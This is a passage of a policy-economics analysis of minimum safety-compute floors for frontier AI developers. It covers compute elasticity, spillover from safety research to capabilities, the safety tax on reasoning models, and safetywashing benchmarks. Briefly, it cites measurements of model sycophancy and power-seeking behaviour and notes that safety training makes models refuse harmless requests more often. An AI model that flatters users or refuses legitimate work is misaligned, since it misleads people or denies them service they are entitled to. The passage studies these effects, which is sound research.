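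The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, the period in Gan's model might last longer than 18 months, and a floor would have more time to take effect. If the period took 36 months at full speed, cutting the capability share from 50% to 40% would delay the endpoint by 1.7 months instead of 1.3. If AI accelerated research so much that the period took only six months, the delay would be about 0.6 months.

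## Where the extra safety compute comes from

The delays calculated so far assume that capability research gives up all the extra safety compute. But a developer could also take the compute from customers, or use compute that it would otherwise have left idle or never bought. The developer with the 50/5/45 split has these options under a floor of 15% of all compute:

- It can take 10 units from capability research, which delays the endpoint by about 1.3 months on Gan's clock.
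- It can take 10 units from customers, who fall from 45 units to 35. Capability research stays on schedule.
- It can buy more compute and leave both uses alone. It then needs about 11.8 extra units, because the floor also applies to the compute it adds.

If compute doubles every six months, an 11.8% increase is about one month's growth. A developer that could get all its chips a month early would not have to slow down. The fixed-budget premise rules this out, so the premise needs testing.

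### How a research budget responds to a floor

A minimum safety share makes capability research more expensive. If a fraction s of research compute must go to safety, the developer needs 1/(1−s) units of research compute for every unit it uses on capabilities. With a 20% minimum, that is 1.25 units. If the developer did no safety research before and gets no value from it now, the effective price of capability compute rises by 25%.

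The developer's response depends on its elasticity of demand, η, which is roughly the percentage by which it cuts its capability compute when the price rises by 1%. If η is constant, then:

**Capability compute, after ÷ before = (1 − s)^η**

Capability compute makes up a fraction 1−s of research compute once the floor applies. Dividing by 1−s gives the total:

**Total research compute, after ÷ before = (1 − s)^(η − 1)**

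The table shows what a 20% floor does to a developer that previously used 100 units of research compute, all of it for capabilities.

| η | Capability compute | Safety compute | Total research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89 units (−11%) | 22 units | 112 units (+12%) |
| 1 | 80 units (−20%) | 20 units | 100 units (no change) |
| 2 | 64 units (−36%) | 16 units | 80 units (−20%) |

If η equals 1, the developer's research budget stays fixed, and capability research loses exactly the share that the floor requires. If η is below 1, the developer increases its budget and protects part of its capability research. If η is above 1, research has become so expensive that the developer does less of it overall. Capability research then loses more, and safety research gets less, than the fixed-budget argument predicts.

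If compute doubles every six months, the simple formula gives a delay of about 1.9 months when η is 1, half that when η is 0.5, and twice that when η is 2.

These figures overstate the effect on a developer that already does some safety research. With the 50/5/45 split, safety already has 9.1% of research compute, so a 20% floor raises the effective price of capability compute by about 14%, not 25%. On a fixed budget, capability research falls by 12%.

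The effect is also smaller if safety research is useful to the developer. Suppose each unit is worth half its cost, perhaps because it prevents some expensive failures. The effective price then rises by 12.5% for a developer that previously did no safety research. If η is 1, capability compute falls by 11% and total research compute grows by 11%. So a developer might increase its research budget even if its demand for compute is fairly sensitive to price.

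The value of η for a frontier developer is uncertain. It should be high if labor can replace missing compute and low if it can't, and some of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggest that it can while others suggest that it can't. A developer that fears losing its place to a rival would probably pay a lot to keep its capability compute, which suggests a low η.

Anthropic's recent purchases fit a low value. The company took on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, according to the amended share-offering documents described in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That equals about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, and the expense helped turn a quarterly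 operating profit into a loss. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company expects to use even more short-term compute in the near term.

Anthropic was evidently willing to pay a premium. But demand for its products was growing quickly at the time, so its purchases don't show how it would have responded to a higher price alone. It might also be willing to pay a premium to serve paying customers but not to do research that a regulator requires.

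### Why one developer can buy more compute and the industry cannot

Anthropic could afford to meet a moderate floor by buying more compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, as in the company's sample week, meeting a 20% floor without cutting capability research would take 17.5% more research compute. That would cost about $1 billion per half-year at average prices, or about $2 billion at double those prices. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September.

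In a case study listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Campbell Hutcheson likewise argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

Finding the chips is harder. Anthropic describes itself as compute-constrained, with customers wanting more than it can supply. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that developers must book much of their capacity years in advance, before they know how much customers will use. New data centers also need electricity, and connecting them can require grid upgrades and more power generation. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users.

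A developer that needed more compute within a few months would therefore have to rent existing capacity. For example, SpaceX rents some of its data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. But no one else can use the chips that a developer is renting.

If a floor covered every buyer, they could not all escape it by renting from one another. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed and every buyer has η at 0.5. Under a 20% floor, each buyer tries to increase its research compute by 12%, which pushes up the price of compute until it is 25% higher and they no longer want more. Total research compute is unchanged, and capability research loses 20% of its compute, just as it would on a fixed budget. The owners of the chips gain because buyers pay more for the same chips.

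The result is the same for any value of η, because the price of compute adjusts to keep total compute equal to the fixed supply. So the fixed-budget premise can hold for an industry even when it is false for every company in it.

In practice, a minimum safety share would not cover every buyer of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably have access to less than half of the world's total. If these developers wanted more, they could outbid smaller developers and other companies for it.

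If research at the covered developers used half of a fixed stock of chips, and η were 0.5 for all buyers, a 20% floor would cut the covered developers' capability compute by about 16%. The cut would be 11% for a single developer facing a constant price, and 20% if the floor applied to all buyers. The price of compute would rise by about 12%, and buyers outside the rule would use about 6% less. The covered developers use much of their compute to serve customers, so their research probably takes well under half of the world's supply, which would bring the cut closer to 11%.

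Some developers would not have to buy or rent more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together hold around a third of the world's AI compute, and guesses that their AI labs use about half of that. The rest goes to uses such as Google's cloud business and content recommendation. Google could move chips from those businesses to its AI lab, but Anthropic has no such businesses to draw on. A floor that covered only the lab would not account for this transfer.

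Long contracts also make it hard for a developer to reduce its compute. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Even if a floor makes research less attractive, a developer that has to pay for its chips anyway has little reason to leave them idle. It might let short-term rentals lapse or use more compute to serve customers, but a quick 20% fall in total research compute, as in the η = 2 case, seems unlikely.

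The compute budget is much less fixed over several years. The Tribune reports that Anthropic's commitments now total about $895.4 billion, about half of which it expects to incur before December 2030. A developer that knew of a floor well in advance could include the extra safety compute in its next orders. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. A floor announced 18 months ahead might therefore cause less delay than one that took effect immediately, if chipmakers and power companies could meet the extra demand.

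Some of this compute might come from spare capacity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) warns that Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments if revenue growth slows further. It might then have to pay for chips that customers don't want, and safety research could use them at little extra cost. Today's idle chips are less useful for this purpose because they include spares and racks not yet in use.

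### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

If a developer can't obtain more compute, it must take the compute for extra safety research from customer services or capability research. Gan asks which source a regulator should prefer if it wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting the services that customers lose.

In the baseline case, customers may lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received between the start of Gan's scenario and its endpoint. That allows the safety share to rise from 5% to a constant 14.8%. All of the increase comes from customers, whose share of compute falls from 45% to 35.2%. Capability research keeps its 50%, and no capability arrives late. Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5% of the value because Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of compute, which makes each additional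 unit worth less than the one before.

Taking compute from capability research also hurts customers, because better models reach them later. In Gan's model, capability research stops at the endpoint, which frees a large amount of compute, so a later endpoint delays that compute too. The size of this second loss depends on whether customers can use the freed compute.

Gan finds that customers and capability research are equally good sources of extra safety compute when customers would get 63.5% of all compute after the endpoint. Above this threshold, customers are the better source, because taking compute from capability research would delay the endpoint and postpone a large increase in the service customers get. Below it, capability research is better. If customers could use all the freed compute, their share after the endpoint would be 95%, so the safety compute should come from them. If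 they could never use more than their original 45%, it should come from capability research. In that case, the best constant split that Gan tested gives capability research 40.7%, safety 14.3% and customers 45%, and delays the endpoint by about 1.2 months.

The threshold is very sensitive to Gan's assumptions. A higher threshold favors taking compute from capability research. Above 100%, capability research is the cheaper source no matter how much compute customers could use.

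| Assumption | Baseline | Alternative | Threshold with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research's initial share of compute | 50% | 65% | 97.4% |
| | | 35% | 46.6% |
| Elasticity of research speed (ε) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 98.2% |
| | | 1 | 41.1% |
| Share of safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | One half | Three quarters | 75.2% |
| Value of customer services | Square root of services | Fourth root of services | 239.9% |
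| | | Services to the power 0.75 | 42.9% |
| Services that customers may lose | 11.5% | 34.5% | 106.5% |

The first two assumptions determine how much delay each percentage point causes. A developer with a large capability share loses only a small fraction of its capability compute when it gives up one point, and a low ε means that loss slows research less. The third matters because some safety learning continues without dedicated compute, for example from studying deployed models. A slower pace gives that learning more time, while moving compute from customers to safety barely helps it.

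The value of customer services is the weakest part of the calculation. Gan calls the square root a choice about how to value services, not an estimate. He also cites Demirer and colleagues, who estimate that a 1% fall in the price of tokens, the units of text that models process, raises use by just over 1% in the short run. If this response is read as a measure of value, the benefit of extra compute to customers diminishes much faster than under the square root, which would favor taking safety compute from capability research almost regardless of the other assumptions. But customers may respond more strongly in the long run, once they have had time to build AI into their work.

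The length of the scenario hardly affects the threshold, which is 60.6% if the full-speed schedule takes nine months and 60.9% if it takes 36. A longer schedule lengthens the delay from cutting capability research, but it also lengthens the time that customers who fund safety go without some of their compute.

### What developers' spending implies

In Gan's model, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the extra safety compute should come from capability research if that research uses more than about 64% of compute, and from customers' compute if it uses less than 42%. How much of the freed compute customers could use later affects the answer only when the share is between those figures.

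Recent spending falls on both sides of the upper figure:

| Developer and period | Share of compute spending outside customer service | Source of safety compute under Gan's rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | Capability research |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Depends on customers' later use |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Close to the dividing line |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Probably capability research |

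The OpenAI figures are Epoch AI estimates that Gan cites. The Anthropic figures come from the company's filing, which puts compute for paying customers at no more than 38% of compute spending in 2025 and no more than 27% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI independently estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on compute for customers in 2025, so research and development took about 60% of the two combined.

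Gan concludes from the 2026 figure that Anthropic should fund extra safety research by slowing capability work. That may be right, but the 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research, so capability work gets less than that. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million out of $8.95 billion, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. If 6% of that went to safety, the remainder is at least 62% of all compute. That minimum is slightly below Gan's dividing line, and Gan acknowledges that the true share could be below it too.

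The split also changes quickly. Anthropic used at most 44% of its compute spending to serve paying customers in the first half of 2025, so the maximum share fell by 17 percentage points in a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research share fell from about three quarters to about half. If a regulator fixed the source of safety compute in advance, the split could easily have changed by the time the rule took effect.

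Most of the compute at stake is used for experiments rather than the final training of new models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The rest included experiments, data generation and unreleased models. A developer that lost a fifth of its capability compute could therefore keep its final training runs unchanged and run fewer experiments. This would mostly reduce the capabilities of later models, because the developer would have fewer new methods to use in building them.

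Gan's rule describes what a regulator should want, but a developer might choose differently. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on compute to serve paying customers. Yet the company kept most of its compute for other purposes while customers wanted more than they could get. Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of research compute more than the revenue that unit would earn. Such a company might meet a safety floor by further limiting customers' compute, even where Gan's rule implies that the extra safety compute should come from capability research.

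There is some reason to doubt this, because the revenue ratio is an average, and the next customer a company turns away may be worth more or less than that. Customers who can't get enough service may also move to a rival and stay there, and Anthropic needs their revenue to pay for the compute it has ordered. The extra safety compute therefore seems more likely to come from a mixture of the two sources than from either alone, which would make the implicit tax lower than the third premise implies.

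Developers can also take compute from customers without giving them a worse service, if the models need less compute to run. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency. Efficiency gains free chips that the company could use for safety research, capability research or serving more customers. Without a minimum safety share, some of those chips would probably have gone to capabilities, so using them for safety can still slow capabilities somewhat.

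A company could meet a minimum safety share by taking compute from customers, which is a loophole for supporters who want the minimum to slow capabilities. AI Futures Project's proposal for a separate minimum share for customers would close part of this loophole. If the customer share were at its minimum and total compute were fixed, any extra safety compute would have to come from research or idle chips. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides it among training, research and customers, so outsiders would need better records to check either minimum.

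### Evidence from compute prices and other rules

If developers respond to a floor by competing for chips, compute becomes more expensive for all of them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager have modeled how compute prices affect safety. Each developer in their model divides its spending between performance, which helps it compete, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. Jensen, writing as quevivasbien, summarizes the results in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*.

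When the developers are identical, cheaper compute increases safety only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance, meaning that an equal increase in spending on both would raise safety relative to performance. If instead more capable models need an ever larger share of compute to make them safe, more expensive compute improves safety. If a floor raises chip prices, it could therefore strengthen or weaken developers' incentives to do more safety work than it requires.

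The model also suggests a risk in letting wealthy developers buy their way out of a slowdown. Safety tends to be highest when one developer has an overwhelming advantage, but a small advantage can be worse than none, because the developers who are behind may give up safety to catch up. A floor would stop them from cutting safety research below the required share, but they could still cut other precautions, such as the time they spend testing an AI system before release.

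Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that subsidies or taxes tied to developers' behavior would probably work much better. One example is a discount on compute for developers that pass a safety audit. A discount on compute for safety research would have a similar aim. A developer that used it to buy more chips could meet a minimum safety share while taking less compute from capability research.

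Research on other industries gives some idea of whether companies absorb the cost of a rule or cut back. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied France, where many labor regulations apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Just below that size, the share of firms that innovate drops sharply, and firms respond less to growing demand for their products, since growth would bring them under the regulations. The economists estimate that the rules reduce innovation in the French economy by about 5%, and that the loss is in incremental rather than radical innovation.

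This is evidence against the idea that firms simply pay the cost of regulation and keep innovating as before. But the French firms could avoid the cost by staying small, which a leading AI developer could hardly do. The comparison fits companies just below the frontier better. If a floor applied only above a certain amount of compute, some of them might limit their growth to stay below that amount.

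A Chinese tax policy is closer to a required research share because it gives a lower tax rate to firms whose research and development spending exceeds a set percentage of their sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Zhao Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that firms reported significantly more research spending as a result, but estimated that about a quarter of reported spending was other expenses relabeled as research. The policy rewards firms for reaching a threshold and doesn't punish those that miss it, so firms had more reason to increase their budgets than they would under a floor. It also counts all research, so its results don't show whether a company required to do more of one kind would do less of another.

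## When safety research also advances capabilities

Some safety research also advances capabilities. This capability spillover reduces the slowdown from a safety floor. If the extra safety compute would otherwise have served customers, the spillover can even make capabilities advance faster than they would have without the floor.

### The spillover rate

Let θ be the amount of capability research that one unit of safety research replaces. If θ is 0.3, ten units of safety research advance capabilities as much as three units of capability research. A developer that uses x units for capability research and s units for safety research then has:

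**Effective capability compute = x + θs**

With θ at 0.3, each unit of safety research counts as 0.3 units of capability research. The developer with 50 units for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers therefore starts with 50 + 1.5 = 51.5 effective units of capability compute. A 15% floor raises its safety research from 5 units to 15. If the ten extra units come from capability research, effective capability compute falls to 40 + 4.5 = 44.5. That is a drop of 13.6%, compared with 20% if safety research added nothing to capabilities. If the ten units come from customer use, effective capability compute rises to 50 + 4.5 = 54.5, an increase of 5.8%.

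| Spillover rate θ | Change if capability research pays | Change if customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −22.2% | −2.0% |
| 0 | −20.0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | −15.7% | +3.9% |
| 0.3 | −13.6% | +5.8% |
| 1 | 0% | +18.2% |
| 1.5 | +8.7% | +26.1% |

On Gan's clock, a drop of 13.6% delays the endpoint by about 0.8 months, compared with 1.3 months without spillover. An increase of 5.8% brings it forward by about 0.3 months.

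When all the extra safety compute comes from capability research, a floor speeds up progress only if θ is above 1. Safety research would then be a better way to advance capabilities than capability research, and a developer that knew this would probably have moved the compute to safety research without a floor.

Much lower values of θ matter if the developer takes part of the compute from customers. The floor then slows progress only if the fraction taken from capability research is larger than θ. If θ is 0.3, a developer that took three of the ten units from capability research and seven from customers would advance at the same pace as before.

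Spillover also matters more when a rule leaves little compute for capability research. AI Futures Project models a policy that gives customers 70% of compute, safety research 25% and capability research 5%. It assumes, rather than estimates, that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research would, which implies a θ of 0.2. Half of the developer's effective capability compute would then come from safety research.

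The relevant θ is that of the research the floor adds, which may differ from the average for existing safety research. A developer has commercial reasons to do the most useful safety work first, so the projects it adds under a floor may have less spillover. But it also chooses which projects to add, and it gains most from those that improve its models while still qualifying as safety research. This choice could easily outweigh the first effect if the rule defines safety loosely.

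### Human feedback and safety training

The best-known case of large spillover is learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI used this method to align InstructGPT. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, people on average significantly preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to a version of GPT-3 over 100 times larger, with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

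That result doesn't give a value for θ, because people were judging how helpful the answers were, and a model can become more helpful without learning to solve harder problems. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than the model it was trained from on some tests of question answering and translation, though OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary training text into the process. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work that found training on human feedback caused similar losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

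Safety training can do much more damage to models that reason at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They tried two datasets. Responses in DirectRefusal give a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long reasoning. They measured the model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new requests.

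| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points. This contradicted the SafeChain paper's earlier finding that the data could improve reasoning on some tests. Two other 32-billion-parameter models also lost accuracy on the science test, although one of them lost only a single point with SafeChain.

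Later work suggests that much of this loss is avoidable. Huang and colleagues had guessed that safety data does less harm to reasoning when it resembles what the model would have written itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by rewriting safety data to match the model being trained. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher with DirectRefusal and 21.2% higher with another dataset than after ordinary training on the same kind of data, and the model remained as safe. The model lost more reasoning ability the further the data was from its own style.

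Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *SAVeR²* to remove the loss of reasoning ability altogether. Their method trains a model on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, it calculates one change to the model that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. If the step is small enough, the safety change then does not harm performance on the reasoning problems used in that step. They report better safety and fewer refusals of harmless requests, without a loss of general reasoning, in models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters.

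The method protects reasoning by discarding part of the safety change whenever the two conflict. Sun and colleagues limit this loss by choosing the reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety change. The model also practices mathematics and coding during the same process, so their result isn't evidence that safety training alone preserves reasoning.

These studies compare a model before and after safety training, whereas θ describes how safety research affects the development of later models. The two effects can differ greatly. Training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal took about ten minutes on eight chips, so a large loss of reasoning ability can result from a negligible amount of compute relative to any safety floor. A developer could also release the safer model and keep the stronger one for its own research, in which case its internal frontier wouldn't move back.

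AI now does part of a developer's research, so safety training would slow that research if the developer had to use the weakened model internally. θ could then be negative, and a minimum safety share would slow capabilities by more than the simple argument implies. But a developer could try to avoid this by spending its extra safety compute on methods like those of 2026, which are meant to make models safer without weakening them. The evidence from safety training therefore suggests that θ is near zero for reasoning ability and higher for usefulness to customers.

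### Robustness, evaluations, interpretability and automated research

Robustness researchers try to keep a model safe when people deliberately attack it, for instance by disguising a harmful request. Their work includes some of the clearest cases of safety research that does little to advance capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable. Sun and colleagues also train on disguised requests, but they combine this with reasoning practice, so their results don't isolate the effect of robustness work on capabilities.

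Evaluations can have large spillovers because capability researchers need hard tests too. For example, GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was designed for experiments in scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Huang and colleagues use it to test reasoning ability, and any developer can use it to check whether a new training method works. An evaluation of whether a model would help someone make a weapon is less useful for this purpose.

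The training studies provide little evidence about interpretability, which examines how a model arrives at its outputs. Interpretability research can leave the model unchanged, in which case testing it before and after wouldn't reveal any spillover. Capabilities would improve later, if capability researchers used the findings to work out why a training method failed or to design a better one. A single useful discovery could outweigh many projects with no effect, so the average θ is hard to estimate even in principle.

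Automated alignment research, in which AI systems study how to align other AI systems, probably has the most potential for spillover. A system that can design experiments, write code and interpret results for safety research can do much the same for capability research. If a developer used its safety compute to build a better automated researcher, the spillover could be larger than any of the training studies suggest, because the same system could speed up all of the developer's later work. If the developer only ran an existing system on safety problems, the spillover might be small.

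This overlap complicates other rules as well. AI Futures Project suggests a possible rule that would let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. The project would ideally exempt safety research, but would drop the exemption if companies could game it.

### What safety benchmarks measure

A company might also present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they tested how easily common safety benchmarks allow it. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on the main pattern in its results across twelve standard benchmarks. This score captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

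A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
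| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation quality, as a stand-in for human preference | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' choices between two models' answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
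| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking behavior in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

How closely a safety property tracks capabilities also depends on how researchers measure it. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Among chat models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had only a 20.1% correlation. A developer could improve its Brier score just by training a model that gets more answers right.

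Ren and colleagues found that companies report safety scores that correlate with capability. Google DeepMind, for example, reported scores on part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability and the benchmark's creators intended it only as a comparison for another part. If regulators judged safety research by scores like these, a developer could satisfy them by building a larger model.

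These correlations show that more capable models do better on many safety tests, but they do not estimate θ, which is about whether safety research produces more capable models. A method could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without affecting its other abilities, even though the two usually rise together. Ren and colleagues also note that a low correlation does not make a benchmark a good measure of safety.

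In newer experiments, Huang and colleagues tested three reasoning models built from the same base model. The base model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of requests. The reasoning model that gained 18 percentage points on GPQA gave harmful answers to 60.4%, the one that gained 15 points to 50.7%, and the one that gained 9 points to 29.5%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but here greater capability came with less safety, as it did with sycophancy. A company could not have passed off these capability gains as progress on refusing harmful requests.

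### Revenue from safer models

Safety research can also speed up capabilities by increasing the developer's revenue. If the research lets the developer release a model sooner or sell it to more customers, the developer can buy more compute and use some of it for capability research.

Safety research would have to be very profitable for its revenue to offset the slowdown. Suppose a developer spends half of any extra revenue on compute, and uses half of that compute for capability research. Each dollar of compute moved from capability research to safety research would then have to bring in four dollars of extra revenue to replace the lost capability compute.

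Some evidence suggests that safety work brings in revenue. Gan cites Anthropic's share-offering documents, which state that the company has delayed releases and initially limited access to models so that its safety measures could keep pace with their capabilities. The company could presumably have sold the models earlier if it had finished those measures sooner. Alignment also made InstructGPT a better product, and *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to unaligned models of similar size.

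The same essay also describes a case in which safety measures may have made a product less competitive. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Two competitors with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more popular. The products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not have been the reason. Still, customers have an obvious reason to leave a model that refuses harmless requests, and Sun and colleagues say that existing safety methods for reasoning models make such refusals more common.

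The revenue effect of a binding floor is probably smaller than these examples suggest. A developer already has a reason to pay for the safety work it needs to release a model, so much of the research a floor adds would be work that doesn't pay for itself. Extra revenue also takes time to become extra capability research, since developers order much of their compute years in advance. And a company that already has more demand than it can serve may gain few sales from a safer model until it gets more chips.

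### How to classify mixed research

A regulator could try to prevent spillover by counting research as safety only if it does not advance capabilities. Dean and Larsen do this by defining capability compute strictly, to include work with "any positive capabilities effects". If companies applied the rule perfectly, everything left in the safety category would have a θ of zero or less, and a floor paid for by customers could not speed up capabilities.

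The same rule would make a floor more demanding. Suppose three of the five units the developer now spends on safety also help capabilities. Under the strict definition, the developer has 53 units of capability research and 2 of safety research, so a 15% floor requires 13 more units of safety research instead of 10. If all 13 came from capability research, the implicit tax rate would be 13 ÷ 53, or 24.5%, compared with 20% under the looser definition.

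The developer might well cut the three mixed units first, because they would no longer count toward the floor and would compete for compute with projects that do more for capabilities. Human feedback, better oversight of capable models, and automated alignment research could all lose compute this way, even if some of them do more for safety than the work that counts.

A strict rule about what counts as safety research could favor a cruder training method over one that companies would be more willing to use in their products. Training on DirectRefusal would easily qualify because it makes the model much worse at reasoning. Sun and colleagues' method might not qualify, because it includes practice in mathematics and coding.

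Dean and Larsen's exception for work with minimal effects on capabilities would soften this somewhat. Under their proposal, people and AI systems would classify workloads together. Each company would publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. That would expose a company that put large training runs in the wrong category, but it may not reveal that a safety experiment also produced a better training method. Dean and Larsen list misclassification among the loopholes that worry them most, and warn that it can happen without deliberate deception.

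AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and its publication requirement is meant to avoid having to separate the two. A company would have little reason to use its required safety compute for capability research if its competitors also got the results.

Publication could still speed up the industry as a whole. Suppose three developers with the 50/5/45 split face a 15% floor, take the extra compute from capability research, and have a θ of 0.2. If they keep their safety research to themselves, each loses 15.7% of its effective capability compute. If they publish it and each can use all three developers' results, each loses only 3.9%. Publication would have to reduce θ by two thirds, to about 0.07, to bring the loss back to 15.7%. The gain from sharing would be smaller if the developers' findings overlapped, but it could still be considerable.

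Mandatory publication could also make the safety research less useful. AI Futures Project points out that a company might keep its most advanced code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, so the results might not apply to its most advanced models. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, and would raise the minimum share from its low starting level only once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress.

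As an alternative, the group suggests that auditors confirm that the work is safety research, estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights from it, and adjust the floor accordingly. If θ were 0.3, for instance, and the added safety compute came from capability research, a regulator that wanted to cut effective capability compute by 20% would need a floor of almost 20% of all compute instead of 15%. This approach would keep useful mixed research in the safety category, but auditors would have to estimate θ, which nobody knows.

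### What it costs not to know the spillover rate

Gan calculates how much this ignorance matters to a regulator that must set fixed compute shares before learning how safety research works. The regulator considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, and whether it advances capabilities, among other things. Safety research advances capabilities in three of the 13, with a spillover rate of 0.2.

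The chosen shares must keep customers' losses and the delay within fixed limits under all 13 possibilities. Gan then compares the resulting risk of catastrophe with the risk under the best shares the regulator could have chosen had it known which possibility was true. The difference, which economists call regret, is the extra risk that comes from not knowing.

The largest regret is 5.9 percentage points in the main case, where customers may lose 11.5% of the value of their services and can later use all the compute that capability research frees. Learning whether spillover exists would reduce this regret to zero, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not change it.

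With the shares the regulator chooses, the probability of catastrophe is about 58% if safety research is as productive as Gan's baseline assumes, and about 97% if it is only a quarter as productive. But the best division of compute is the same in both cases, so knowing how productive safety research is wouldn't change the regulator's choice.

Spillover from safety research to capabilities reduces what customers lose when a regulator requires more of that research. They give up some compute but get better models sooner, so the regulator could require more safety research within the same limit on their losses. A regulator that doesn't know about the spillover stops at a safety share of 14.5%. The faster progress by itself raises the risk only slightly, from 58.1% to 58.7%. Most of the regret comes from the additional safety research that the regulator could have required but didn't.

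The size of the effect depends on Gan's scenario, in which catastrophe has a 75% probability at full speed, and on the assumption that the regulator could learn about spillover perfectly and at no cost. The result also depends on the regulator's goal. Gan's regulator wants to reduce risk while limiting losses to customers, so spillover is a benefit that it fails to take advantage of. The same spillover would be a problem for a regulator that uses a floor mainly to delay capabilities, because more safety research would bring the endpoint closer while capability research stayed at 50% of compute.

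## Why a common floor acts as a coordinated slowdown

A developer that raises its safety share alone loses ground to its rivals, but a floor that binds all developers can slow them all without changing their ranking.

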